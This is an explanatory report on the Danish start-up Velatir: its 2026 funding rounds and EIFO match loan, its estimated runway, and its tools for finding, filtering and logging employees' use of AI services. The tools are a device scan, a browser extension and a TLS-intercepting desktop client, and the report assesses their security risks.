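# Velatir's €5 million round and its tools for controlling AI use in European companies

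## What Velatir sells and what happened in August 2026

On 20 August 2026 Velatir, a start-up in Odense, Denmark, announced that it had raised €5 million in seed funding. Velatir sells software that lets a company see which AI tools its staff use, restrict those tools and keep a record of what passes through them. A seed round is an early sale of shares to investors, usually when a company has a product and its first customers. Velatir had closed a "pre-seed" round of roughly €1.35 million six months before.

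Spintop Ventures, a Nordic venture capital firm investing in Velatir for the first time, led the August round with the Danish fund Ugly Duckling Ventures, which had already led the pre-seed. The fullest account of the deal, The Next Web's *Velatir raises €5m to sell European companies control over their own AI*, also names Norrsken Evolve, which had backed the preseed too; Jan Oberhauser, founder and chief executive of n8n, whose software links apps and AI models into automated workflows; and Thomas Visti, a former executive at two robot makers. EIFO, the Danish state's export and investment fund, added a match loan, which a public fund makes alongside private investment and which Velatir will have to repay.

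Velatir's announcement presented Visti as a former chief executive of both robot makers, Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots. According to The Next Web, Visti was chief commercial officer at Universal Robots and became a chief executive only at Mobile Industrial Robots. FinTech Global's *Velatir raises €5m to scale AI infrastructure in Europe* repeats this small error. The Next Web and Tech.eu's *Velatir secures €5M seed funding to expand its AI infrastructure across Europe* also print the same quotation from one of the founders. Agreement among several articles about this round is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears, because much of their content comes from the company. At least one source comes from an investor. Spintop Ventures' *Velatir*, a page on the firm's own site, lists the company among its holdings, with Ugly Duckling and Norrsken Evolve as co-investors.

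Velatir plans to use the money to expand in Europe and hire staff. Chief executive Michael Blicher Sørensen said the company would open an office in Stockholm on 1 October and then another every quarter until the end of 2027. He said Paris would probably be next because French customers were asking for the product. Arab Founders' *Denmark-Based Startup Velatir Raises €5M to Expand Enterprise AI Governance Platform* gives a workforce of 30 and a plan to nearly double it by the end of the year, but these details need some caution because the report is less careful than others and puts the company in Copenhagen. Velatir has told reporters that it wants to become the fastest-growing AI company in Europe.

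In Vestbee's *Danish AI startup Velatir raises €5M to accelerate European expansion* (2026), Spintop partner Helen Agering said the firm invested because companies need secure foundations before they can adopt AI widely, and because Velatir had shown "exceptional execution and traction". Such praise is expected from an investor when a round is announced. The usual measure of traction for a company like this is annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscription contracts. The Next Web wrote that Velatir had disclosed neither revenue nor customer numbers, but Arab Founders reports revenue of close to $1 million and 80 customers.

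Velatir has four founders, whose backgrounds, as described in the press, fit the product fairly well. Michael Sørensen led security audits across Meta's data centres and previously worked on electronic warfare for the Danish armed forces. Christian Møller, the chief operating officer, is a lawyer who ran a large European financial group's implementation of the EU's AI Act and of DORA, the EU law on the resilience of financial firms' computer systems. Elias Sørensen, the chief technology officer, has patented a way of controlling vehicles with AI. Andreas Paulli, who runs product, previously worked at the software company Usercentrics on rebuilding the administrators' dashboard of Cookiebot, a tool for cookie consent on websites.

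### The contract in the chatbot

An employee at a consultancy, short of time before a meeting, might paste the whole of a long client contract into a free chatbot and ask which clauses look risky. The answer may be useful, but the consultancy has no agreement with the company that now has the contract, the client never consented, and nobody else at the firm knows. If the client asks a year later which outside companies have handled its documents, the firm will unknowingly give a wrong answer.

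This is called shadow AI, which means staff using AI tools for work without their employer's approval or knowledge. The employee in the example means no harm, and the firm may already have had a written policy against unapproved tools, but it has no way to notice when someone uses one.

AI agents increase the risk. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task by taking actions, such as sending an email or changing a file. The chatbot only returned text about the contract, but an agent with access to the employee's mailbox could send the client an amended copy before anyone had read it.

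The EU AI Act places some duties on deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, as well as on the companies that build the systems. A consultancy that has never written any AI code can be a deployer, and it will struggle to meet any duty that attaches to a tool it does not know about.

Velatir's main tool for cases like the pasted contract is a browser extension that the employer installs for its employees. According to Velatir, the extension checks each prompt against the employer's rules before the prompt leaves the browser. Velatir calls the record of one interaction between a user and an AI service a trace, and two programs, which it calls agents, check every trace. Gatekeeper checks whether the employer allows the service. Data Protector, which the documentation calls Data Protection, looks for personal data, financial information, passwords and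 intellectual property. Velatir's *What Are Agents?* gives an example much like the consultancy's case, in which one interaction triggers both agents because it contains personal information and goes to an unapproved service. The employer chooses how each agent responds. An agent set to Observer only logs what it finds, so the contract would still reach the AI service. An agent set to Enforcer can block the prompt or refer it to a person for a decision.

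"Control" here means an employer's control over how its staff and systems use AI. It differs from AI control, a field of safety research on how to use an AI model safely even if the model is trying to get around its overseers.

The rest of the product draws on the same records. Managers can see which AI tools are in use, who uses them and what they cost. Staff can look up AI tools in a catalogue of more than 4,000, which Velatir calls an app store. Velatir says the whole product runs on European-owned and hosted infrastructure, without hyperscalers (the very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google).

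Besides the risk of leaks, Velatir's pitch addresses what FinTech Global sums up as a "permission problem". On that view, AI trials stall at most firms because nobody owns the decision to go further or can see enough to make it, and a record of AI use helps a cautious firm say yes. The idea is reasonable and would explain why a managing director might want the product as much as a security officer does, but so far it is the seller's own view of its market.

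### From an approval kit to company-wide monitoring

Velatir's first product was a kit for software developers, and it could have done nothing about an employee pasting a contract into an AI tool in a browser.

Sources disagree on when Velatir was founded. Vestbee, a publication on European start-ups, gave the year as 2023 in February 2026 and as 2026 that August. The Hub's company profile, *Velatir*, gives 2025. The software's history is better documented. PyPI is the public library from which Python programmers download code, and its release feed, *recent updates for velatir* (2025), lists the first version of the kit on 3 May 2025 and a second fourteen minutes later.

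The kit was for companies building their own AI agents. If an agent could send emails to customers, for example, the developer added one line above the code that sent them, and the kit then stepped in whenever the agent tried to run that code. According to Velatir's instructions, the kit first sent Velatir's server the name of the action and its details, such as the recipient and subject line, and could add the AI model's own explanation of what it was doing. The server gave one of three replies. "Approved" meant the email went out at once. "Denied" meant it was not sent, and the reviewer could attach a note asking for a change. "Pending" meant a person still had to decide, and the kit checked back every five seconds until they did. By default there was no limit on the number of checks, so an agent could wait indefinitely for a decision. Velatir described the kit's version for JavaScript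 and TypeScript, the main languages of web programming, in much the same terms.

Velatir's founders presented the product on two websites where makers of new software look for early users. Product Hunt's *Velatir* (2025) dates the first launch to 28 May 2025. One of the founders wrote there that AI models "still make small, costly mistakes, especially on edge cases", and that this was not good enough for regulated work. The founder argued that making the model smarter was slow and expensive, and that reviewing its output afterwards did not fit how teams work, so Velatir put a person at the moment of decision. The founder also said that the kit was already running in factories, a claim that rests on the founder's word. A week later, in *Show HN*, Michael Sørensen, posting on Hacker News as michaelsorensen (2025), described the product as a way to pause an automated process, ask a human by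 email, text message or workplace chat, and then resume. In the post, which received no comments, Sørensen wrote that Velatir was working with teams in manufacturing and finance.

For the rest of 2025, the company kept improving approvals. Its plan for the third quarter promised more channels for reviewers, risk levels for different events and a way to test approval rules before using them. The fourth-quarter plan listed escalation paths, cover for reviewers who are out of the office, and a mode for learning from reviewers' past decisions. Neither plan included a browser extension or a way to discover shadow AI. Velatir also built an approval step for the workflow company n8n, and offered it as a central place for reviews that n8n's users would otherwise have to set up separately in each workflow. n8n's *Velatir integration* lists Velatir as a partner and states that n8n has verified the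 connection. The integration already existed when n8n's founder invested in Velatir in August 2026.

Velatir's wider product appears in early 2026. On 4 February, Laoun (2026) reported on the pre-seed round in *Danish startup Velatir raises €1.2M to build trust-based European AI infrastructure* and described a platform that "monitors and maps AI usage across an organization" and sends risky requests to reviewers. By 24 February, Velatir was offering a Firefox extension that monitors employees' use of AI services. By April, it had rewritten its documentation around the extension, the detection of AI programs on company devices, traces and the Velatir agents. The index no longer listed the pages on developer kits, approval flows and reviewers' channels that had filled the older documentation. The latest release of the Python kit on PyPI is from 19 October 2025.

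That puts the public change between the last quarter of 2025 and the first days of February 2026. Work on it may well have begun earlier, since a published plan may not include everything a company is building. The timing also fits Arab Founders' report that Velatir had no customers in January. If that report is right, the customers who came in 2026 bought the monitoring product, and the approval kit had been more of a trial run.

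The founders' reason for changing course is less clear. None of the outlets that covered the August round mentioned the change. The closest thing to an explanation is an article on Velatir's site, *Why Your Browser Holds the Key to AI Discovery*, which was online by March 2026. It argues that a company cannot assess a risk it has not identified, and that the company loses control of sensitive data whenever an employee pastes it into an AI tool. The article cites an IBM survey in which 38% of employees admitted to sharing sensitive work information with AI tools without permission. It also says that 98% of organisations have staff who use unsanctioned apps, but that figure covers unapproved apps of every kind, so it is weak evidence about AI use in particular.

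There is probably also a simpler commercial reason, though this is inference. The approval kit could only act on agents that a customer's developers had built and connected to it, so in 2025 it was no use to companies that built none. Companies that did build agents still couldn't use it to learn anything about the chatbots their staff opened in a browser. An extension needs no programming. An IT department can install it on every computer in the firm, and it produces results as soon as people start work.

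Velatir's newer product keeps the human decision point from the older one. The escalate setting now applies it to employees' prompts as well as agents' actions. In May 2026 the company's home page, Velatir's *See how AI is being used, control what matters*, advised customers to start with the extension, learn how their staff use AI, and then add approvals for particular actions, through a developer kit if necessary. Velatir's *About Us* still gives the mission as bringing human judgment into AI systems, and Spintop's page on its new investment repeats that text almost word for word, with nothing about monitoring staff. A buyer who reads only those pages would expect a rather different product from the one the 2026 documentation describes.

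### Since the announcement

It is not clear whether the Stockholm office opened on 1 October. No report of an opening had appeared by early December 2026, but that is weak evidence, because a company of thirty people can rent a few desks in another city without press coverage.

In early October, The Hub's profile of Velatir listed 32 employees, compared with the 30 that Arab Founders reported in August, and one vacancy, for a marketing manager in Odense. At that rate, Velatir would end the year well short of doubling its staff. But such profiles are often out of date, and the company may advertise jobs elsewhere.

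The same profile, on The Hub, calls the product "the AI enablement layer", and the company's stated purpose is to make traditional companies "AI-native". In June 2025 Velatir was described as a "human decision layer", and by May 2026 its home page used the term "control layer". Tech.eu's August report calls it an "infrastructure layer".

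## What the funding figures show about the company

Velatir raised money in August 2026 by selling shares to Spintop Ventures, Ugly Duckling and the other investors, and by borrowing from the state fund EIFO. It has not published the share price or the size of the loan.

A company that sells new shares never has to pay the money back, but its founders then own a smaller share of it. For example, if investors put in €4.5 million and agree that the company is then worth €20 million, they own 22.5%. Velatir has not disclosed a valuation, as The Next Web noted, so both figures are invented. Shareholders are paid last if the company fails and often get nothing, but there is no limit on what they can gain if it does well. An ordinary lender is paid before shareholders, but is owed a fixed amount and gains nothing extra if the company succeeds. EIFO's match loan is mostly an ordinary loan, but it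 also gives EIFO a small share of the gains.

### What a match loan costs and requires

EIFO lends companies one krone for every krone of private investment, up to a low limit. In a slide deck for founders, EIFO (2025) set the range at DKK 500,000 to DKK 3 million (about €67,000 to €400,000) and counted most other EIFO financing towards the limit. EIFO's *Match Loan* (2026) allows DKK 5 million (€670,000) in special cases. According to the Danish business ministry, Erhvervsministeriet, 282 companies have borrowed DKK 537 million under the scheme, an average of about DKK 1.9 million each.

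The loan normally runs for six years. The company pays nothing for the first three, while EIFO adds interest to the debt every quarter, and then repays the debt in quarterly instalments over the last three. The interest rate is five percentage points above CIBOR3, a benchmark for three-month lending between banks in Copenhagen. If CIBOR3 stayed at 2%, a loan of DKK 3 million would grow to about DKK 3.7 million by the end of the third year, and twelve equal instalments would total roughly DKK 4.1 million.

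EIFO also charges an "exit bonus" of 5% of the increase in the company's value, up to the amount of the original loan. On a DKK 3 million loan, the bonus reaches that cap when the company's value has risen by DKK 60 million (about €8 million). A successful borrower could therefore pay around DKK 7.1 million (€950,000) for the use of DKK 3 million. Selling shares instead could easily cost the founders more. At the invented valuation of €20 million, €400,000 buys 2% of the company, which would be worth €2 million if someone later bought the whole company for €100 million.

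The loan gives the company more money without shrinking the other investors' stakes. In exchange, EIFO's claim ranks ahead of theirs. EIFO takes a first-ranking floating charge, meaning a claim on whatever the company owns at the time, up to the nominal amount of the loan, and it restricts dividends until the loan ends. The founders are not personally liable. According to the same slide deck, EIFO requires "no securities", which probably refers to the founders' own property, because the charge over the company's assets appears two slides later.

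To qualify, a company must be registered and have its business base in Denmark, and have an innovative product that can grow, positive equity and enough money to last 12 months from when EIFO pays out. It must also have earned less than DKK 3 million in total since it was founded. The 2026 summary gives this limit as DKK 30 million, apparently by mistake, since the Danish version, EIFO's *Matchlån*, gives it as DKK 3 million.

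The revenue limit is compatible with the report that Velatir has close to $1 million in annual recurring revenue, which is more than DKK 6 million. EIFO counts revenue in published annual accounts, according to its *Match Loan* web page, and Velatir's 2026 sales will not appear in any accounts until 2027. If anything, the loan supports the view that Velatir sold very little before 2026.

It is harder to tell how closely EIFO examined the company. Under the process in the slide deck, the founders and investor pitch to EIFO together, and EIFO assesses the business case before deciding. But the government order behind the scheme, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om Danmarks Eksport- og Investeringsfonds matchfinansieringsordning*, also lets EIFO lend alongside investors it has approved without approving the individual company. Velatir's loan could have been made either way. The Danish state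 expects some of these loans to fail, and the order lists DKK 77.1 million for 2026 to cover losses.

### Whether the €5 million includes the loan

The sources don't make clear whether the €5 million includes EIFO's loan. Tech.eu wrote that Velatir raised €5 million and that EIFO "also participated through a matching loan", which could mean either. The Next Web wrote that EIFO "added" a loan, which slightly suggests that the loan was on top of the €5 million. Tech.eu's database entry for Velatir suggests that the loan was included, since it counts EIFO among six investors in a €5.0 million round and has no separate line for debt.

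EIFO limits the size of its loans, so the uncertainty is small. If the €5 million includes the loan, the investors paid between €4.3 million and €4.9 million for their shares. If the loan came on top, Velatir received at most about €5.7 million.

The Hub's profile of Velatir lists a total of €6.3 million raised to date, which is the sum of the €5 million and the earlier round of DKK 10 million. If the loan were additional and Velatir counted it, the total should be at least €6.4 million. So the loan is probably part of the €5 million, or else Velatir leaves it out of its totals.

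### The pre-seed round and the founding year

The Next Web put Velatir's earlier round at DKK 10 million, or roughly €1.35 million. Laoun reported €1.2 million in February, when Velatir announced the round.

The best evidence comes from an investor's audited accounts. UDV The Nest Fund II's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) shows that the fund, the Ugly Duckling fund that backed Velatir, signed a binding agreement in 2025 to invest in Velatir ApS (a Danish private limited company) by 20 January 2026. The report prints the sum as "DKK 7.468 thousand". Danish uses a full stop to separate thousands, so this must mean DKK 7.468 million, or almost exactly €1 million.

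The fund therefore supplied most of the round, whichever total is right. A total of €1.2 million leaves about €200,000 for Norrsken Evolve and any other investors, and DKK 10 million leaves about €340,000. Both are plausible. Nordic 9, a database of Nordic deals, lists the round at DKK 10 million in an entry dated 20 December 2025. The larger figure therefore came first, which makes a late top-up an unlikely explanation for the difference. More likely, one total includes money that the other leaves out, or somebody rounded up. The Hub's €6.3 million fits DKK 10 million better, although a €1.2 million round and a very small EIFO loan would add up to the same amount.

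Velatir announced the two rounds six months apart, but it had its first investor's signature by the end of December. The real gap was therefore closer to eight months, which is still quick. The new round is about 3.7 times the size of the earlier one if that was €1.35 million, or 4.2 times if it was €1.2 million. Neither ratio measures how much the business grew, because a seed round is normally larger than a pre-seed.

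The fund's accounts also show that Velatir ApS was already signing contracts in 2025, so the founding year Vestbee gives, 2026, is wrong. The other two reported years are 2023 and 2025. The founders may have begun working together in 2023 and registered the company later. The registration date is in the public Danish company register.

The register will be less useful for sales figures. Section 32 of the Danish Financial Statements Act lets smaller companies leave out revenue and start their income statement at gross profit. The Ugly Duckling fund's own accounts, for example, start with a gross loss. Velatir's 2026 accounts, once published, may show its profit or loss, debts and average number of employees, but not its revenue.

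### Eighty customers and a million dollars

Arab Founders reported that Velatir had 80 customers in six countries and nearly $1 million in annual recurring revenue. The Next Web had found no such figures disclosed, but the two reports don't necessarily conflict, since a company can leave numbers out of its press release and still give them to a reporter who asks.

Arab Founders' figures most likely come from an interview with Sifted, a publication that covers European start-ups, though Arab Founders names no source. FinTech Global credits Sifted for its account of the round, and both FinTech Global and Arab Founders report a remark by Velatir's chief executive that AI has made work more complicated for companies when it was supposed to make it simpler. If so, the numbers are Velatir's own. The Hub's profile also lists Velatir in six markets, but start-ups normally supply the details for such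 profiles themselves.

Velatir's reported revenue was approaching $1 million from 80 customers, an average of just under $12,500 (about €10,700) per customer per year. Arab Founders reports that customers range from five to 20,000 employees and are typically mid-sized. A firm of 200 people paying the average would spend about $5 per employee per month, a believable price for office software.

A few customers may pay far more than the average. Ten customers paying $60,000 each and seventy paying about $5,700 each would give the same total, and losing two or three of the ten would then hurt the company badly. Arab Founders mentions finance, legal services and government as sectors but names no customer.

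Recurring revenue also differs from money earned. A contract signed in late August adds its full yearly value to the total, although the customer has used the product for only a few days. If contracts arrived at an even pace from January, Velatir would have earned only about $300,000 by the end of August. If Velatir really had no customers in January, no one-year contract had come up for renewal by the end of August, so nobody outside the company can know yet how many customers will stay.

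Eighty customers in about seven months is a good start for Velatir, if the number counts only paying customers. Fortune (2026) reported that Geordie, a British firm that secures AI agents, had roughly 30 customers eight months after its seed round, though those may be much larger organisations.

### How long the money lasts

A start-up's runway is the time until its money runs out. Velatir has not published its costs, so any estimate rests on assumptions.

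Without revenue, €5 million would last Velatir 11 months from September 2026, running out in August 2027. With revenue steady at the reported level, about €850,000 a year, it would last 13 months. These estimates assume that "nearly double" the 30 people Velatir employed in August means 58, and that it hires the new staff at an even pace between September and the end of December. They also assume that the whole business, including salaries, offices, servers and travel, costs €100,000 per employee per year. Velatir would then spend about €1.5 million in the last four months of 2026 and €480,000 a month from January.

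The cost per employee is the weakest of these assumptions. The table shows how many months €5 million would last from 1 September 2026 at three costs per employee, and how long it would last if Velatir did not expand its staff.

| Yearly cost per employee | 58 staff, no revenue | 58 staff, steady revenue | 30 staff, no revenue | 30 staff, steady revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €80,000 | 14 | 17 | 25 | 39 |
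| €100,000 | 11 | 13 | 20 | 28 |
| €120,000 | 10 | 11 | 17 | 22 |

Velatir's revenue grew from nothing to nearly $1 million in about seven months, so assuming it will stay flat is too pessimistic. If the company kept adding contracts at that pace and lost no customers, with 58 staff at €100,000 each, the money would last nearly 17 months, into January 2028.

Whether the €5 million includes EIFO's loan matters little here, because even the largest possible loan on top of the €5 million would pay for only about six more weeks at the higher staff level. Some of the pre-seed money may also have been left in August, but probably not much, since 30 people cost €250,000 a month on the same assumptions.

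EIFO required 12 months' runway, which provides a rough check on these estimates. A company planning to double its staff, with costs of €100,000 per head and no revenue, would narrowly fail that condition. The budget EIFO saw therefore presumably included some sales, cheaper staff or slower hiring. If hiring has been as slow as The Hub's October profile suggests, the two right-hand columns are more accurate.

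Velatir plans to open an office every quarter until the end of 2027, but in most of the cases with 58 staff, its money would run out before then. The company must therefore be counting on fast-growing sales or on another round during 2027. Start-ups often plan this way, but a firm that signs a one-year contract in December 2026 may be relying on a fundraising that has not happened yet.

### Whether €5 million is a large round

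Recent deals with a similar profile suggest that Velatir's €5 million round is fairly ordinary. Skyfora, a Finnish weather-forecasting company, raised a €4 million seed round, according to *Ugly Duckling Ventures Investment in Skyfora* (2025) by Castrén & Snellman, the law firm that acted for Ugly Duckling. Nordic 9's *Moxso raised a €4.7 million seed funding round led by Seed Capital* (2025) covers a security software company in which Ugly Duckling also invested, and lists a €5 million seed round for the chip company Skycore Semiconductors two months later. Optiak, a Spanish-founded start-up that also sells companies a control layer for AI, raised €4 million in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Optiak raises €4m to build an orchestration layer for enterprise AI*.

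Velatir's earlier round was fairly small for a pre-seed led by Ugly Duckling. The fund also put together a €3 million round for Palette, a Copenhagen software company (Vestbee, *Palette lands €3M pre-seed to build AI operating system for teams*, 2026). The Clock & Cloud round it invested in was €1.5 million, much closer to Velatir's pre-seed (Castrén & Snellman, *Ugly Duckling Ventures Investment in Clock & Cloud*, 2025).

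These deals are too few, and too many of them share an investor, to show what is typical across Europe. That would require the median from a large deal database such as Dealroom or PitchBook. The median could well be lower than these examples suggest, because small rounds are less likely to get their own article.

### What the investors' backing is worth as evidence

The Next Web reported Velatir's claim that its sales had grown fast enough for it to put the round together in two weeks. If that is accurate, the investors wanted to buy, and at least one, Ugly Duckling, needed little persuading. It had owned part of the company since the winter and could have followed its sales month by month.

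It is unclear what the fortnight covers. EIFO says its process takes about a month after a start-up has found its investor, and it pays out only when the share sale completes, so a round that included a match loan would normally take longer than two weeks. Perhaps the fortnight ended when the investors agreed, before the paperwork was done, or perhaps EIFO was unusually quick.

Two weeks is enough time to read the contracts, question the founders and telephone some customers, but not much time to test whether Data Protector recognises a confidential contract in every chatbot an employee might open. Neither Spintop nor Ugly Duckling has published such a test. Investors have less reason to run one than a customer does. They need the company to become much more valuable, which depends on the market and the sales team as well as the software, and they can absorb a loss. Ugly Duckling's fund has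 DKK 138.75 million in commitments from its own backers, so the €1 million it promised Velatir in 2025 was about 5% of the total. If Velatir failed, one big success elsewhere would more than make up for it, but a consultancy whose client's contract ended up in a chatbot would have no other investments to offset the harm.

Spintop's decision to invest is better evidence about Velatir than Ugly Duckling's. Spintop is a new investor with no earlier investment to defend, whereas Ugly Duckling already holds shares and benefits if the new round raises their value. In May 2026, the managers of Ugly Duckling's fund called the early development of their six companies "very promising" and said they expected outside investors in a couple of them that year. Velatir met that expectation when Spintop joined in August. The managers' praise is weaker evidence because it appears in the management's review,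 which the auditor's opinion does not cover.

Paying customers would be more persuasive than any investor because they run the software on their own staff's computers. Their first renewals should be due from early 2027.

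## Finding and recording the AI that staff use

Surveys and traffic data suggest most companies that look for shadow AI will find some, but a particular company can't determine how much it has from published figures.

One of the largest surveys is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, for example by putting company information into free public tools. This figure depends on employees knowing the policy and being honest about breaking it. KPMG also earns money by advising companies on AI, although university researchers led the study.

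*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Humlum and Vestergaard, two economists who sell no products in this market, found that many Danish workers use chatbots without their employer's encouragement. They surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, and linked the answers to government employment records. 83% of workers had used chatbots where employers encouraged it, compared with 47% where employers did not. Some of that 47% worked for firms that had no objection, so the figure isn't a measure of shadow AI.

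Netskope, an American security company, inspects its customers' cloud traffic, so its figures do not rely on staff reporting their own AI use. Its *Cloud and Threat Report* for 2026 found that 47% of the people using generative AI at its customers used personal accounts, down from 78% a year earlier. The share using accounts managed by their employer rose from 25% to 62%, and some people used both. Companies that buy Netskope's products probably watch their staff more closely than most, so personal account use may be higher elsewhere. The fall is easier to believe, because Netskope sells protection against shadow AI and gains nothing from reporting less of it.

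If that trend continues, more of the risk will come from what staff put into approved tools. Velatir's Data Protector, which looks for sensitive content, would then matter more than Gatekeeper, which checks whether the employer allows the service.

Velatir collects information through a scan of each computer, a browser extension and a desktop client. A company can use any of them without the others.

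### The device scan

The scan looks for AI applications installed on a computer and does not read what staff type. Velatir publishes the whole script, so an IT department can check what it does before running it.

The IT department first puts a small file containing the company's Velatir key on each computer. It then runs the script once a day through the software it already uses to manage devices, such as Microsoft Intune or Jamf Pro. The script downloads a list from Velatir of AI tools and the traces each one leaves on a computer. On Windows, these traces are running programs, folders, entries in the registry (Windows' settings database) and running containers, which are packaged programs that developers often use. The macOS and Linux version looks for the same traces, except registry entries, and also for AI extensions in code editors.

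The script then sends Velatir the machine's hardware identifier, network name and operating system, along with the tools it found. It does not send a user name. If it finds a tool in a personal folder, it reports only the general location it was searching for, not the folder owner's name. Most companies know who has which laptop, though, so they can usually connect the result to a person.

An application that the script finds installed may not have been used for a year. The script can detect some tools only while they are running, so it may miss a program that someone closed an hour earlier. The results are best read as a list of things to ask about.

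The Windows instructions also seem to have a small fault. Velatir suggests running a check once a day, and the check starts a new scan only if at least 24 hours have passed since the last one finished. If Intune runs the check at the same time every day, the previous day's scan will have finished slightly less than 24 hours earlier, so scans will run only every second day. Running the check every few hours would fix this.

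On macOS and Linux, the instructions make the file containing the company's key readable by every user of the computer. A buyer should ask Velatir what else the key gives access to.

### The browser extension

The extension reads what staff send to AI websites. Velatir's *Browser extension MSI* describes one Windows installation package that covers Chrome, Edge and Firefox. Other browsers, including Brave and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, need a different method.

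Velatir says the extension works in four steps. It adds a monitoring script to a page as the page loads. The script captures the prompt when the user presses Enter or clicks the send button. The extension then sends the content to Velatir's servers, where the Velatir agents evaluate it. Based on that evaluation, the extension allows, blocks or flags the request. It also reads the AI service's reply as it appears on the screen.

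The extension filters each prompt before anything leaves the browser. Velatir's listed features include automatic detection and redaction of personal data, and a search for patterns such as passwords and access keys. It is unclear how much personal data the extension removes. If it removed everything, Data Protector would have none left to find on the server, but any data it left in would reach Velatir. Velatir also writes that the extension sends "all LLM interactions" for evaluation, without making clear what the filter removes from them first. A buyer can find out by asking for an example of a prompt before and after filtering.

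The extension can also attach information about the employee's place in the company. Velatir's *Directory context* describes an optional helper program for Windows that looks up the user's department, office and groups in the company's staff directory. It sends department and office names unchanged but replaces each group's name with a code. It does not request email addresses, telephone numbers or photographs. According to Velatir's *Microsoft Entra*, managers can then break down AI use by team "without singling out individuals". A department of two people still offers little anonymity.

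The extension requires access to the user's data on all websites in Firefox, which lists browsing activity and website content as data the extension must collect. Velatir's description of the product mentions only AI sites. The browser does not enforce that limit, so the employer relies on Velatir to keep to it in this and later versions of the code.

The browser stores also give a rough idea of how many people use the product. The Chrome listing for Velatir's June 2026 version shows 2,000 users, and the Firefox listing for the August version shows 82. That is an average of about 26 for each of the 80 customers Arab Founders reported, which is low because the customers are typically mid-sized companies. But the total leaves out Microsoft Edge, the standard browser on Windows, and some customers may still be trying the product on a small group or using only the scan. It would be worth asking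 Velatir how many employees the 80 contracts cover.

### The desktop client and TLS interception

A browser extension cannot detect a prompt that someone types into Microsoft Word or a code editor. Velatir's desktop client is for these cases. It has to read encrypted traffic, which requires a deeper change to the computer than an extension does.

Applications encrypt almost all their internet traffic with a protocol called TLS. Encryption doesn't stop an application from connecting to an impostor, so an online service also presents a certificate, a digital document that links the service's name to a public key. The service uses its matching private key to prove that the certificate belongs to it. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls a name, signs the certificate.

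The application also needs a list of authorities to trust. Windows and macOS each come with one, containing the root certificates of the authorities that Microsoft and Apple have approved. When Word connects to Microsoft's Copilot service, it checks that a chain of signatures leads from the service's certificate to one of those root certificates. If there is no such chain, Word refuses the connection.

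A program between Word and Copilot cannot read the encrypted traffic it passes along unless it impersonates Copilot, which requires a certificate in Copilot's name. No ordinary certificate authority would sign one, so Velatir adds its own root certificate to the computer's list of trusted certificates. Its client can then produce certificates that Word accepts. Many corporate security products use this technique, called TLS interception.

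In Velatir's case, the interception takes place on the employee's own computer:

1. The operating system diverts outgoing web connections to Velatir's proxy, a program through which the traffic passes.
2. The proxy reads the name of the server the application wants to reach, which the application sends unencrypted at the start. It also checks which application is asking.
3. If both are on Velatir's list, the proxy presents its own certificate and decrypts the traffic. Otherwise it passes the connection along unopened.
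4. The proxy opens another encrypted connection to the AI provider and forwards the traffic.

The proxy can read the prompt and the reply as they pass between the two connections. It records both, along with the name of the AI model and the number of tokens, the word fragments that providers count to measure use.

Limiting decryption to listed applications is sensible. Velatir's *How it works* calls decrypting every connection on a device "intrusive and risky", and the proxy shouldn't decrypt an employee's visit to a bank's or doctor's website. But Velatir's claim that the proxy decrypts a connection only if the application, the server's name and the "request path" all match can't be quite right. TLS encrypts the path, which is the part of a web address after the server's name, so the proxy would have to decrypt a request before it could check the path. It therefore probably decrypts some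 requests from listed applications to listed servers that have nothing to do with AI. Those requests may never reach Velatir's servers, but a company explaining the system to its staff should ask Velatir to clarify this.

Velatir says the client does not read files, browser history or the clipboard, and does not record keystrokes or the screen. Employees see only an icon in the corner of the screen until a Velatir agent blocks something.

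### What the new root certificate puts at risk

Once a computer trusts Velatir's root certificate, it will normally accept certificates issued under it for any website, including sites outside the short list of applications that Velatir's proxy decrypts. Someone who stole the right private key could therefore make a false certificate for the company's bank. If the thief could also intercept an employee's connection to the bank, for example on a hotel's wireless network, the browser would show no warning.

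This makes the location of the private key important. The proxy creates certificates as it needs them, so it must have a private key on every computer. Velatir includes the same root certificate in the packages that all customers download, which is harmless because a certificate contains no secret. But Velatir does not explain whether each installation makes its own private key or many installations share one.

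Sharing a key between computers would be a serious mistake. In 2015, security researchers discovered that Lenovo had sold laptops with an advertising program, Superfish, that used the same private key on every machine. A researcher soon extracted the key from one laptop, and anyone who had it could then impersonate websites to the others. A separate key for each computer is safer, but the problem remains if all the keys depend on one root certificate that every customer trusts. Velatir could reduce the danger by restricting its root certificate to the domain names of AI services. Its documentation doesn't mention such a restriction, but a buyer's security team can check for one by opening the certificate.

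A company can also use its own certificate authority, so that a leak at another customer doesn't affect it. Velatir's *Bring your own CA* instructs the company to put the authority's certificate and private key on every computer, where Velatir's proxy uses them. A thief who took the key from one laptop could therefore use it against all the others. A company that chooses this option should create a separate authority for it, because the key to its main one should never be on an employee's laptop.

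Interception also changes which program checks the AI provider's identity. Word receives only the proxy's certificate, so the proxy has to check the provider's. If the proxy does this badly, Word cannot detect the error. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric et al., 2017) tested popular interception products and found that nearly all made connections less secure and many introduced severe vulnerabilities. Those products are now old, and Velatir's did not exist at the time, so the findings are a reason to test Velatir's client, not evidence that it is faulty.

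The client runs with high privileges on Windows, checks for new versions every four hours and installs them automatically. This fixes faults quickly, but someone who broke into Velatir's update system might be able to run software on every customer's computers. Velatir signs its installers and lets customers ask for their own update schedule, which gives IT departments time to test each version first.

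These are ordinary risks for this kind of software, and for some companies the record of AI use will justify them. A company whose staff use AI only in the browser can avoid them by using just the extension, which Velatir advises is enough in that case.

### How much AI use the three methods cover

Velatir advertises that it covers more than 4,000 AI tools in the browser. Its desktop list in May 2026 had seven entries: GitHub Copilot, Microsoft Copilot inside Office, the separate Microsoft Copilot application, Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Claude for Word and ChatGPT for Word.

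| | Device scan | Browser extension | Desktop client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on | Windows, macOS, Linux | Chrome, Edge, Firefox and several related browsers | Windows 10 and 11, macOS 13 or later |
| AI tools covered | Those on a list the script downloads | More than 4,000, according to Velatir | Seven applications |
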